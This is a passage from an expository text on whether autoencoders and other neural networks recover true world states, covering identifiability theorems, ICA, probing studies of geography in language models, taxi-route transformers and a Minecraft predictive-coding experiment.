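*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that choosing another distribution does not avoid the problem. For any distribution with a density and at least two independent entries, there are infinitely many invertible maps that leave the distribution unchanged and make every new entry depend on every old one. Suppose there are two entries, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. One can convert each to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair and convert back. The point (0.5, 0.84) becomes (0, 1), then (−0.71, 0.71) after a turn of 45 degrees, and finally (0.24, 0.76).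 The new points are again spread evenly over the square, but each coordinate is a nonlinear mixture of the two original entries.

A method that uses only the observations therefore cannot determine which set of factors is the true one, and a code disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even infinite data would not change this. The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real environments may have structure that a suitable network could exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which assumptions about the data and the network they rely on.

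Their experiments suggest that the assumptions built into VAEs at the time did not reliably disentangle the true factors. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the VAE on seven image data sets, with six settings per variant and 50 random seeds for each combination. The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Variant and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. They also found no dependable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. All the models shared one network architecture, and most of the images were simple, so the study doesn't rule out better results from other designs.

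### Independent components and extra information

Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older method for separating mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. It assumes that the sources are independent and that each recording is a weighted sum of them. If two sources are each spread evenly over a range, their joint values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and the two coordinates are no longer independent, because an extreme value of one forces the other towards the middle. ICA can therefore find the right orientation. It can't do this for Gaussian sources, because their joint values form a round cloud that rotation doesn't change.

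When an autoencoder's code matches the true factors up to a rotation, linear ICA can find that rotation. Nelson and colleagues applied it to the codes of plain autoencoders trained with weight decay on four image data sets. The average score for how well each entry of the code held a single factor, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on the KL term. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the theory behind the method also assumes that the factors are not Gaussian and that the mapping from factors to pictures nearly preserves distances. On photographs of a real robot, the method scored only 0.44, while the best rival scored 0.51. Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose training settings, so these are best-case results.

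Nonlinear ICA allows any invertible function from sources to observations, as a camera would require. Without further information, it has no unique solution. Khemakhem and colleagues supply that information as an auxiliary variable, which can be a label, a time index or earlier data. In their identifiable VAE, the distribution of the codes depends on this variable, and the entries of a code are independent of one another when the variable is fixed.

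Suppose position and brightness each have a standard deviation of 1 in the first hour, and the standard deviation of brightness rises to 3 in the second. A code rotated by 45 degrees is as good as the original in the first hour, but in the second its two entries have a covariance of 4 instead of 0, which violates the assumed independence. If only the averages changed from hour to hour, the rotation could not be detected, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that Gaussian factors remain mixed in that case.

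The theorem requires the auxiliary variable to supply enough different conditions, at least 11 for a code of five entries whose means and spreads both vary. It also assumes that different states never produce the same noise-free observation. Even then, each entry can generally still be distorted separately. Khemakhem and colleagues consider this harmless in many applications, but it matters for a map because it can turn p into p³/100.

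In a test on simulated signals with five sources and 40 time segments, the identifiable VAE's codes had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true sources. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error and withdrew their claim that the proof covers discrete observations.

### Why single frames cannot teach the order of events

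An autoencoder trained on single frames receives no information about their order, so shuffling the frames leaves its loss unchanged. Suppose two identical corridors are each filmed for a day. In one, a trolley rolls smoothly back and forth, and in the other, a trolley jumps to a random place before each frame. If each trolley spends equal time at every place, the two films contain the same pictures equally often. Any autoencoder then has the same loss on both films, so it cannot learn from single frames which corridor has the rolling trolley.

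Neighbouring places may still get similar codes, because their pictures overlap. Suppose the trolley is a white block 8 pixels wide and 6 high on a black background. Moving it sideways by 1 pixel changes 12 pixels, moving it by 4 changes 48, and moving it by 8 changes 96. Neural networks usually turn small changes in the input into small changes in the code, so adjacent positions tend to get similar codes. But moving the trolley by 40 pixels also changes 96, because once two positions no longer overlap, the number of pixels that differ doesn't depend on how far apart they are.

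When an autoencoder receives several consecutive frames as one input, the order of these stacks still doesn't matter in training, but the order of the frames within each stack does. If a trolley rolls at constant speed, two numbers are enough to describe three frames, because the decoder can draw the trolley at p, p + v and p + 2v. A trolley that jumps between unrelated positions needs three numbers. A network with a two-number code can therefore reconstruct the rolling trolley by learning how it moves. Its decoder then contains a small piece of the dynamics, but this covers only the length of the stack and provides no way to enter an action.

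The incentive to learn the speed can be weak. If the trolley moves 1 pixel per frame and the decoder draws it at the middle position in all three frames, only 24 of the 12,288 pixels are wrong. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) found that the codes of three kinds of trained agents, most of which are not built on autoencoders, encoded velocities less accurately than positions.

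### What training on the order can guarantee

Ahuja and colleagues ask how much knowing the dynamics in advance would help identify the true state. The encoder turns one frame into a code, a known rule m advances the code by one step, and the decoder has to produce the next frame. The code can then differ from the true state by a warp a only if a commutes with m, meaning that warping and then advancing gives the same result as advancing and then warping. In an ordinary autoencoder, m leaves the code unchanged, so every warp commutes with it and none is ruled out.

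Suppose a trolley on a long track advances by exactly 1 metre per step. This rules out the cubic warp, because (p + 1)³ is not p³ + 1, but a wobble that repeats every metre, such as p + 0.1 sin(2πp), still fits. If the trolley also makes some steps of √2 metres, and the designer knows which steps are which, no continuous wobble fits both lengths, and only the starting point of the scale remains arbitrary. Ahuja and colleagues prove in general that when several rules are known, the only warps left are those that commute with all of them. They assume perfect reconstruction and no aliasing, and they acknowledge that designers will rarely know the rules exactly. If the designer has only a set of candidate rules, a wrong rule combined with a warped code may be indistinguishable from the right one.

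A recent theorem does not require a known rule, but it applies to LeJEPA, a method without a decoder. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar codes to two related views, such as successive video frames, while keeping the overall distribution of codes Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that the best possible code is the true state up to rotation and reflection if the state is Gaussian and changes in a simple random way. Suppose each state variable has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views. A code entry that is a linear function of the state keeps this correlation, but a purely quadratic one has a correlation of only 0.9² = 0.81, and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear warp, including the swirl, therefore makes the two codes less alike and raises the loss.

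Klindt and colleagues also prove that, in the class of environments they consider, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian states, so it does not cover a trolley that is equally likely to be anywhere in the corridor. Their assumptions also exclude ordinary mechanics, because each variable has to change independently of the others, whereas a trolley's next position depends on its velocity. If training stops short of the optimum by δ, the main part of the error bound is δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the views. This is about 5.6δ for ρ = 0.9 and 51δ for ρ = 0.99, so nearly identical frames give a much weaker guarantee.

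According to *DSReg* (2026), each entry of a LeJEPA code can remain a mixture of several true variables. The paper proposes a method to recover these variables individually, up to their order and signs. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) notes that the LeJEPA theorem covers passive observation and does not establish how the state responds to actions, which a simulator would also need to model.

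Theorems of this kind hold under conditions that training does not meet. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list the gaps for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. Nearly all the results assume infinite data and training that reaches the global optimum. They do not account for weight initialisation, rarely reflect the architectures used in practice, and rely on unrealistically simple models of the data. Such theorems can explain why a method might recover the state and which assumptions matter, but finding out whether a particular trained network has done so requires measurement.

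### Small objects and codes that are too wide

Perfect reconstruction would at least guarantee that the code keeps all the information in the input. With a tight bottleneck, the network has to lose some of it, and training to minimize squared error favors dropping the details that add least to that error, regardless of how much they matter in the environment.

A ball of 2 by 2 pixels covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 picture, or about 0.1%. If the ball is white on black and the decoder never draws it, the squared error is 4. Suppose the lights also flicker, so that the brightness of every pixel varies together with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ignoring the flicker adds 4,096 × 0.05² = 10.24 to the squared error on average. The flicker takes one entry of the code and the ball's position takes two, so a network with one unused entry reduces its error more by encoding the flicker.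 The reconstruction loss has no term for how much the ball matters in a game, even though it may decide who wins.

One can estimate when encoding the ball lowers a VAE's total loss. The ball can be in 63 × 63 = 3,969 positions, and specifying one of them adds at least ln 3,969, or about 8.3, to the KL term. Drawing the ball correctly reduces the squared error by 4, which lowers the reconstruction term by 4c, where c is that term's weight. Encoding the ball therefore lowers the total loss only if c is greater than about 2.1. At c = ½, a common choice, the VAE with the lowest loss leaves the ball out, so more training would not fix the omission.

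Size also affects the order in which a network learns to reconstruct objects. Locatello and colleagues describe the AnnealedVAE, whose designers gradually loosen the bottleneck so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that most reduces the reconstruction error. A box of 20 by 20 pixels drawn 1 pixel out of place produces an error of 40, ten times the error from omitting the ball. The network can therefore reduce the error more by correcting that misplacement than by drawing the ball. A designer could give the ball's pixels a larger weight, but would first have to know where the ball is and that it matters.

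Widening the code removes the pressure to omit the ball, but with 4,096 entries the network can copy its input. The code then represents the ball only as the picture does, through its pixel values.

Between these extremes, a designer might widen the code until the loss stops falling. A noise-free scene with a trolley, flickering lights and a ball needs four numbers, and further entries would not reduce the loss. If the camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel, the noise contributes 10.24 to the squared error, just as the flicker did. Each additional entry can remove only about 0.0025 of this by copying the noise in one pixel, so the loss keeps falling slowly until the code has 4,096 entries. The ball is still easy to distinguish from this noise, since encoding it with two entries reduces the error by 4. In an outdoor scene, moving leaves, shadows and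 reflections could each account for more of the error than the ball, and the code might have to be very wide before it included the ball.

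## Evidence from networks that learned geography

Several researchers have looked for maps inside systems that learned about real places. Of the systems described here, only latent semantic analysis (LSA) amounts to an autoencoder trained on observations. LSA is an older method for summarising text, and it solves the same problem as a linear autoencoder. The others are transformers, which learn to predict the next symbol in a sequence and don't have to rebuild their input from a narrow code. They are useful comparisons because they show how a network can contain the location of every city and still lack a usable map. In the studies of cities, a world model means a map from which one can read locations, while in the study of taxi routes it means a street map that also determines which turns are possible.

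### A rough map from newspapers

People who write about Memphis are more likely to mention Nashville than Chicago. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) tested whether this pattern is enough to locate 50 large US cities, using samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s and no coordinates or distances.

LSA starts with a table A with a row for each word and a column for each paragraph. Each entry is the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph, weighted to reduce the influence of words that occur everywhere. The table for the New York Times had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns. LSA then applies a singular value decomposition, A = UΣVᵀ, and keeps only the 300 largest values on the diagonal of Σ, so each word is represented by 300 numbers.

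The shortened factorisation gives the closest approximation to A, in squared error, among all tables with at most 300 independent rows. A linear autoencoder faces the same problem if it receives the rows of A one at a time, has a code of 300 entries and uses no adjustable offsets. With encoder weights E and decoder weights D, its reconstruction of the whole table is AED, and its total loss is

loss = ‖A − AED‖²

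The code has 300 entries, so AED has at most 300 independent rows and the loss can't be lower than LSA's. The loss equals LSA's if E is the first 300 columns of V and D is the transpose of E.

The two methods therefore reach the same best reconstruction, but their codes can differ, as in the four-city calculation. Louwerse and Zwaan measured the similarity of two cities by the cosine of the angle between their codes. Two cities with the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If an autoencoder slants these codes to (1, 0) and (1, 1), the cosine rises to 0.71 while the loss stays the same. A linear autoencoder could reconstruct the newspapers as well as LSA does and still give a different map.

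Louwerse and Zwaan computed the cosine for every pair of cities and used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities in two dimensions. They then compared the result with the true map.

| Newspaper | Correlation with longitude | Correlation with latitude | Correlation of the whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| New York Times | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Los Angeles Times | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

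The last column comes from bidimensional regression, which fits one map to another before measuring how well they agree. Squaring these values shows that the three newspaper maps account for about 28%, 8% and 18% of the variation in the cities' positions. For comparison, 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet. The average positions they marked correlated at about 0.8 with longitude and latitude separately, but bidimensional regression gave only 0.56.

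The geographic information appears when the cosines combine many of the 300 entries, not in single entries. When Louwerse and Zwaan looked for single entries that followed latitude or longitude, the best correlations were between 0.27 and 0.49, and the best entry was different for each newspaper. Chance alone could explain these results, because with only 50 cities, the best of 300 lists of random numbers would typically reach about 0.4.

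The map could be a product of newspaper format. Articles often open with the name of a city and its state, which could make Memphis and Nashville similar simply because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the study with short word sequences from a web collection of a trillion words, counting how often two cities occurred together. The whole-map correlation was 0.32, so the effect does not depend entirely on the format of newspapers. But this simpler method needed about 250,000 times as much text.

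Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, replicated the newspaper study and raised the whole-map correlation above 0.6 for all three newspapers. Leaving out short documents helped, and codes of 200 entries worked better than codes of 300. They judged these settings on the same 50 cities, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. A code of only two entries performed very badly. This is expected of a linear autoencoder with a tight bottleneck, because the two directions that explain most of the variation in a newspaper may have nothing to do with geography.

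In a further study, Recchia and Louwerse supplied the true coordinates of 1,283 other places. For each of the 50 cities, they found the places that the web text most strongly associated with it, removed distant outliers and averaged the coordinates of the rest. The correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many neighbours they used. However, they used the text only to identify each city's neighbours, and the map comes from the coordinates they supplied.

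*Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2020) examined what text must contain for a model to reproduce a map from it, by controlling how often words occurred together. Traditional models of word meaning, including LSA, could do so only if city names occurred together directly. A different kind of model, which stores individual instances, did not depend on how often the names occurred together. LSA's code therefore seems to reflect geography because newspaper writers have already grouped nearby cities together, much as the lists of neighbours did in Ghiselli-Crippa and Munro's experiments.

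### Learning 5,075 cities from geometric questions

Newspapers mix geography with politics, business and sport. Park avoided this by generating all the training data from the coordinates of 5,075 cities on a flat map. Park labelled each city with a random number and trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about the cities. In a typical example, the distance between cities 865 and 4879 is 769 tenths of a degree. The networks received only the labels and the answers, not the coordinates.

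Five of the seven tasks were to calculate the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle of cities, the angle that three cities form, the compass direction from one city to another, and the perimeter of a shape. The other two were to determine whether one city lies inside a group of others and whether two line segments cross. The networks can learn geography only from the answers to these tasks.

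Memorising every distance would be difficult. The million training examples for the distance task cover at most 8% of the 12.9 million pairs of cities. Based on the dimensions Park gives, the network has only about 1.6 million weights, too few to store a separate distance for every pair.

After training, Park recorded 256 activations (internal values) for each city, fitted a linear probe to 3,250 cities and tested it on 1,250 others. R² rose to nearly 1 for every task except crossing, which the network could not learn when trained on that task alone. So training on any one of the other six tasks was enough for the network to represent where the cities are, even when the only possible answers were eight compass directions or true and false.

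The arrangement of the activations varied greatly by task. Principal component analysis revealed thread-like structures after training on distance and a two-dimensional sheet after training on angles. Compass directions produced separate clusters, and the inside-or-outside task produced a diffuse cloud. A linear probe can recover coordinates perfectly even when the activations are not arranged like a map. Suppose the activations for a city are (p, q, 100w), where p and q are its coordinates and w varies as much as they do but is unrelated to geography. The probe ignores the third entry and scores 1, although the distances between the cities' activations depend almost entirely on w.

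Park compared networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA builds the double-centred table of products used in classical scaling, with an entry for every pair of cities. It then measures how closely two networks' tables match. A score of 1 means the two arrangements of cities are the same apart from shifts, rotations, reflections and overall size. Networks trained on different single tasks had scores as low as 0.48. When each network learned two tasks, every pair of networks scored above 0.84, including pairs with no task in common.

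Park presents this as partial support for the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for one. The support is partial because all the networks had the same architecture. The scores also allow substantial differences. For the rectangle of four cities, for example, a map that flattened all four onto the long axis would still score 0.87 against the true map.

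A network that learned all seven tasks provides better evidence. These included crossing, which became learnable when combined with any other task. Without a probe, the network's first principal components showed a recognisable map of the world. The network contained the cities' positions and also arranged them as they are in the environment, although its training never directly rewarded a map-like arrangement.

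### The cities of Atlantis

Park then added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. Park trained the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of a single task involving these cities, along with a sample of its original training data. If the network stored one position for each city and used it for every task, learning the Atlantis cities through one informative task should let it use them in the others.

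When the network learned the new cities from angles, it could largely use them in other kinds of questions too, but when it learned them from distances, it could use them only in distance questions. The distance data were sufficient to locate the cities, because three distances can fix a position and each Atlantis city appeared in about a thousand examples on average. Adding a second task did not solve the problem, as combinations that included distance generalised less well than the better of the two tasks had on its own.

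Park trained a probe to locate 4,000 ordinary cities, then applied it to the new cities of Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times larger when the additional training had included distances than when it had not. When Park included Atlantis from the start of the network's training, the probe located its cities as well as any others, so their position in the ocean did not cause the errors. A network with about four times as many weights still generalised poorly after training on distances, so lack of capacity is also an unlikely explanation.

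Park suggests that training on distances makes the network store new cities in parts of its activations that the other tasks do not use, but calls the evidence correlational. Whatever the cause, a network can answer seven kinds of question from what looks like one map and still fail to update that map consistently.

An autoencoder that received rows of distances could place a new city without further training, as with the fifth city in the rectangle, if its encoder had learned the right formulas. In Park's experiment, however, a new city is represented by an arbitrary number, so the network can learn its position only by changing its weights.

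### Locations inside language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, had earlier looked for a map in general-purpose language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Llama-2 models and recorded the activations at the end of each name. A linear probe then predicted each place's latitude and longitude from those activations. Newer models have since replaced Llama-2, but the dispute over these results still matters for any claim based on probes.

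The linear probe reached an R² of 0.91 for the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, when tested on places around the world that the probe had not seen. The score was 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places within New York City. A nonlinear probe raised the world score only to 0.93, so the linear probe already captured most of the readable information.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the probe might have created the map. Suppose a model records only which country each place is in. A probe could learn to add the latitude and longitude of France whenever the feature for France is active, and those of Japan whenever the feature for Japan is active. It would place every city at the centre of its country and score well, even though the model contained no geometry.

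Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes with one country left out. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position was. Guessing would give 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a country was left out. In New York, leaving out a whole borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not far from guessing. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models had learned spatial features, and they acknowledge that features for regions larger or smaller than countries could also explain it.

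They also found individual neurons whose activity varied with location, and conjectured that the models represent places by combining reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and neighbourhoods. They suggested looking for these points with sparse autoencoders trained on the models' activations. Code entries that responded only to places in one region would support the conjecture.

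### Whether a readable location is a map in use

In a newsletter post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, arguing that correlating cities with what people say about them is no substitute for a map. He pointed out that the published plot put dozens of cities in the Atlantic and that Louwerse and Zwaan had already extracted geography from text with a far simpler method. The abstract he quoted claims "literal world models", but another version of the paper claims only "basic ingredients of a world model".

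Louwerse and Zwaan made much less accurate maps from newspapers, but they gave their method no coordinates, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probe on thousands of them. When Recchia and Louwerse supplied coordinates, their best correlation for US cities was 0.91, or an R² of 0.83, close to the language model's 0.86. However, they tested only 50 large cities, while the language model's probe had to locate many obscure places.

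The computer scientist Ernie Davis, whom Marcus consulted, proposed a more demanding test. The language model would be asked for the distance between a city that the probe places in the ocean and a city that it places correctly. If the model computes distances from the map, its answer should reflect the map's error. Davis expected that it would not, and he would take that as evidence that the model does not use the map.

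Errors in this test may come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the activations for an ambiguous place name fit a town at 80 degrees west and another at 0 degrees equally well. A probe that minimises squared error should then predict 40 degrees west, in the Atlantic, even though the model represents neither town as being there. Davis also objected that the probe treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 instead of a circle. This is a choice in the probe's design, and jacob_drori's probe for three coordinates avoids it.

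It is still reasonable to ask for evidence that the model uses the information a probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves write that the presence of this information does not imply that the model uses it. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and observing whether the model's answers change accordingly.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, complete sentences naming a city's country. At the twelfth layer, they adjusted the city's activations so that a probe would predict its location either more or less accurately, and then let the model continue.

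Making the location more accurate raised the share of correct answers by only 0.18 percentage points, while making it less accurate reduced the share almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already using the location about as well as it could, so only a loss of information had much effect. But 80 steps of pushing the activations away from the true location may also have damaged other information the model needed, in which case the change in location would explain only part of the drop.

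In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues altered the activations for Tokyo so that the probe gave the coordinates of Buenos Aires, and used a separate classifier to predict the country from the model's last layer. The change raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. A model can also name a country without a map, by memorising that Tokyo is in Japan. Davis's question about distances would be harder to answer from memorised facts.

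Distances between activations also corresponded only weakly to real distances. Chen and colleagues compared the two for pairs of countries and found an average rank correlation of only about 0.2. As in Park's networks, being able to read locations from the activations did not guarantee that the activations were arranged like a map.

Later intervention studies have mostly used small spatial scenes or abstract relations. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used probes and interventions to test the positions of objects and concluded that language models encode a linear model of space. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion. Its probes for spatial variables reached an R² of at most about 0.4. Replacing activations in the middle layers shifted the models' answers towards the substituted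 spatial situation, but different spatial tasks shared few features, and the spatial information influenced the models' decisions only weakly.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied how language models combine relations that a prompt has just introduced. One prompt stated that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. The researchers replaced the activations for the first mention of Beth with those for Eve, taken from a prompt about another family. The models answered as if Alice were Eve's mother and Carol were Eve's daughter, which suggests that they stored the structure of the family tree separately from the names.

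Qin and colleagues tested 11 models on several kinds of relation and found that the models mainly stored links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everyone in a common coordinate system in advance. This may not apply to cities, because a model learns their locations over its whole training rather than from one prompt. But it shows that a model can answer questions about a structure correctly by using separate links, without a single map of the whole.

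The interventions show that changing a language model's representation of location can change its output, which is evidence that the representation is more than a correlation. They do not fully answer Davis's objection, because none of these results shows a model calculating distances between cities from one shared map.

### A street map learned from taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested a map without a probe. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets and constructed routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. They wrote each route as a sequence of compass directions, such as east then north, and trained transformers to predict the next direction.

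One training set contained the shortest routes. A second contained routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, as they might effectively be in traffic, and the third contained random walks through the streets. All the trained models gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new trips. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases.

These results suggest that the models had learned the streets, but checking one turn at a time is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The program contains no information about the board, but it can make an illegal move only after a column fills up.

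The Myhill–Nerode theorem provides a better test for systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the taxi problem, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. Under the theorem, two states are different only if some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. For example, a driver at one intersection may be able to go east twice, while a driver at another reaches a dead end after one block. Both can go east now, so a test of only the next turn would miss the difference between the intersections.

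Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this idea.

- The compression test takes two different routes that lead to the same state. The model should allow exactly the same continuations after both. For each pair of routes, it scores 1 if it does and 0 if it allows a continuation after one route but not the other.
- The distinction test takes routes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the sequences that truly separate the states that also separate them in the model. Precision is the share of the separating sequences in the model that are correct.

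In both tests, the model counts as allowing a sequence if it gives each turn a probability above 1%.

| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

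All the models appear nearly perfect by the usual measures, and a linear probe can identify the current intersection at least 91% of the time. Yet the two models trained on shortest routes treat routes that lead to the same state as equivalent only 5% to 10% of the time. The model trained on random walks distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but it treats routes to the same state as equivalent only half the time. A network can therefore encode the current position in a readable form while its predictions about which streets are open still depend on the route taken to get there.

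An autoencoder that encoded a single photograph of each intersection would avoid this error, because its code would depend on the photograph, not the route. But it could not tell apart two intersections that looked alike.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each model's routes. They kept the true intersections and added false streets only when a route could not be drawn with real ones. Even for the model trained on random walks, the resulting map contained streets that crossed above others and streets labelled north-west that ran east. To test whether a few mistakes could have spoiled an otherwise accurate map, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one.

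The faults made the model trained on shortest routes bad at handling detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds. The training routes averaged about 40 turns, so roughly a third of trips would include at least one detour, and nearly all of those must have failed. The model trained on random walks still completed most trips when half of its turns were replaced.

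The distinction test may be somewhat harsh on the models trained on shortest routes. Their training favors giving a legal but wasteful turn a very low probability, and the test counts any turn below 1% as one the model does not allow. But the failures after detours do not depend on this threshold, because there a model only had to reach the destination from its current position.

The same contrast appeared in models trained on the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games did well on the compression and distinction tests and kept making legal moves after the researchers forced it to make unexpected ones. A model trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed as soon as it was forced to make an unexpected move, although the two models had scored about equally on the usual tests.

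## Evidence from scenes and sensor data

The taxi models received every turn of a route, so in principle they could work out the driver's position exactly. An autoencoder that rebuilds camera images has no such record, so it can encode a position only if the image reveals it, and many places look alike. For most of the networks in this section, a world model means a map, and researchers look for it by reading positions from the code or by comparing distances between codes with distances on the ground. One network also learns where each action leads, so it is closer to a simulator.

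### Two identical rooms

Suppose a building has two identical rooms, one centred at 0 metres along a corridor and the other at 10. A camera in the middle of either room produces the same image. This is called aliasing, when two different states produce the same observation. The encoder computes its code from the image alone, so both rooms get the same code, and a probe gives the same position estimate for both. The estimate with the lowest squared error is 5 metres, which is wrong by 5 metres in each room.

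A longer code or more training would not help. If the camera spends 80% of its time in the first room, the best guess moves to 2 metres and the mean squared error falls from 25 to 16. The error falls because the probe has learned where the camera usually is, while the code is unchanged. If the probe minimises the distance instead of its square, and the camera divides its time equally, every guess from 0 to 10 metres has the same average error of 5 metres, so a probe could place both rooms at 10.

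Aliasing can also make a good code score poorly. If each room is 4 metres long and the camera is equally likely to be anywhere in either, the variance of its position is 4²/12, or about 1.33, within a room, and the gap between the rooms adds another 25. If the code records only the position within the room, even perfectly, a probe for overall position can explain only the 1.33, so R² is 1.33/26.33, or about 0.05. A probe for the position within the room would have an R² of 1 on the same code.

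### A predictor and an autoencoder in Minecraft

*Predictive Coding for Cognitive Mapping* (Gornet, 2027) compares an autoencoder with a network that predicts the next image. The thesis restates an experiment that Gornet and Matt Thomson published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2024. They built an environment of 40 by 65 units in Minecraft, with a cave, a river crossed by a bridge, and two separate areas of forest that look alike. An agent walked the shortest path between random positions and recorded what it saw.

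In the predictor, an 18-layer convolutional network encodes each image, a self-attention layer combines the encodings of recent images, and a network that mirrors the encoder decodes the result into a prediction of the next image. The autoencoder has a similar encoder and decoder, but it receives a single image and rebuilds it. Both networks were trained for 200 passes through 82,630 samples.

The autoencoder's images were more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.039 against the predictor's 0.094, unsurprisingly, since the autoencoder only has to reproduce an image it has already received. But when the researchers trained another neural network as a probe to estimate the agent's position from each model's code, the predictor's code gave much better results. The first version of the study, *Automated mapping of virtual environments with visual predictive coding* (Gornet, 2023), also includes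 a baseline that randomly shuffles the true positions.

| Source of the position | More than 80% of errors are below (units) |
|---|---|
| True position with random noise (standard deviation 4) | 7.12 |
| Predictor's code | 7.3 |
| Autoencoder's code | 13.1 |
| Shuffled positions | 22.24 |

The thesis reverses the autoencoder's figure, putting more than 80% of errors above 13.1, which looks like a mistake made in rewording the earlier text. If the earlier text is right, the autoencoder's code gives the agent's approximate position. The predictor's mean error was 5.04 units, about a third of the 15.87 for shuffled positions.

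The researchers also tested whether distances in the code corresponded to distances on the ground. They took pairs of moments within 100 steps of each other on the same path and calculated the mutual information between the two distances, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The mutual information was 0.227 bits for the autoencoder and 0.627 for the predictor. For comparison, true positions displaced by random noise with a standard deviation of 2 units gave 0.911.

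Even the predictor's code is not a map drawn to scale. Its distances roughly followed a logarithmic curve, with a correlation of 0.827:

distance in code = α × log(distance on the ground) + β

On such a curve, increasing the distance between two places from 2 units to 4 adds as much distance in the code as increasing it from 20 to 40, so the code separates nearby places well but compresses long distances.

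The autoencoder may have done worse because single images are ambiguous, as in the two identical rooms, or because its code contains the position in a form that the probe could not easily use. This comparison does not distinguish between these explanations, but running the same probe on the raw images would have helped.

Both networks are wider in the middle than a usual autoencoder, because the researchers had found that narrow and wide versions reproduced images about equally well. The predictor also has skip connections, which pass information from the encoder directly to the decoder. If the autoencoder has them too, its code need not contain everything its decoder draws. The experiment is therefore good evidence about one loosely constrained autoencoder, but weaker evidence about autoencoders with a tight bottleneck.

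### Whether memory or prediction makes the difference

To test aliasing directly, the researchers built a ring of five rooms coloured, in order, red, green, red, blue and yellow. The two red rooms look identical. The autoencoder's code did not separate them, and the probe placed images from one red room in the other. Gornet gives a mean position error of about 5 units for the autoencoder and 0.07 for the predictor. The logarithmic curve fitted to distances in the ring gave a correlation of 0.288 for the autoencoder and again 0.827 for the predictor.

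Gornet then proves that no autoencoder of this kind can recover the map, by generalizing the argument about the two identical rooms. Suppose two different places s₁ and s₂ give the same image, so that g(s₁) = g(s₂). Then any function h from images to positions has h(g(s₁)) = h(g(s₂)), so it returns the same position for both places and must be wrong about at least one.

The proof covers every network that receives a single image, whatever its training objective, but not an autoencoder that receives several. An agent going clockwise enters one red room from the yellow room and the other from the green room, so the previous and current rooms together are enough to identify every room in the ring. An autoencoder that had to reconstruct both images would need different codes for yellow–red and green–red, so it would separate the red rooms without predicting anything.

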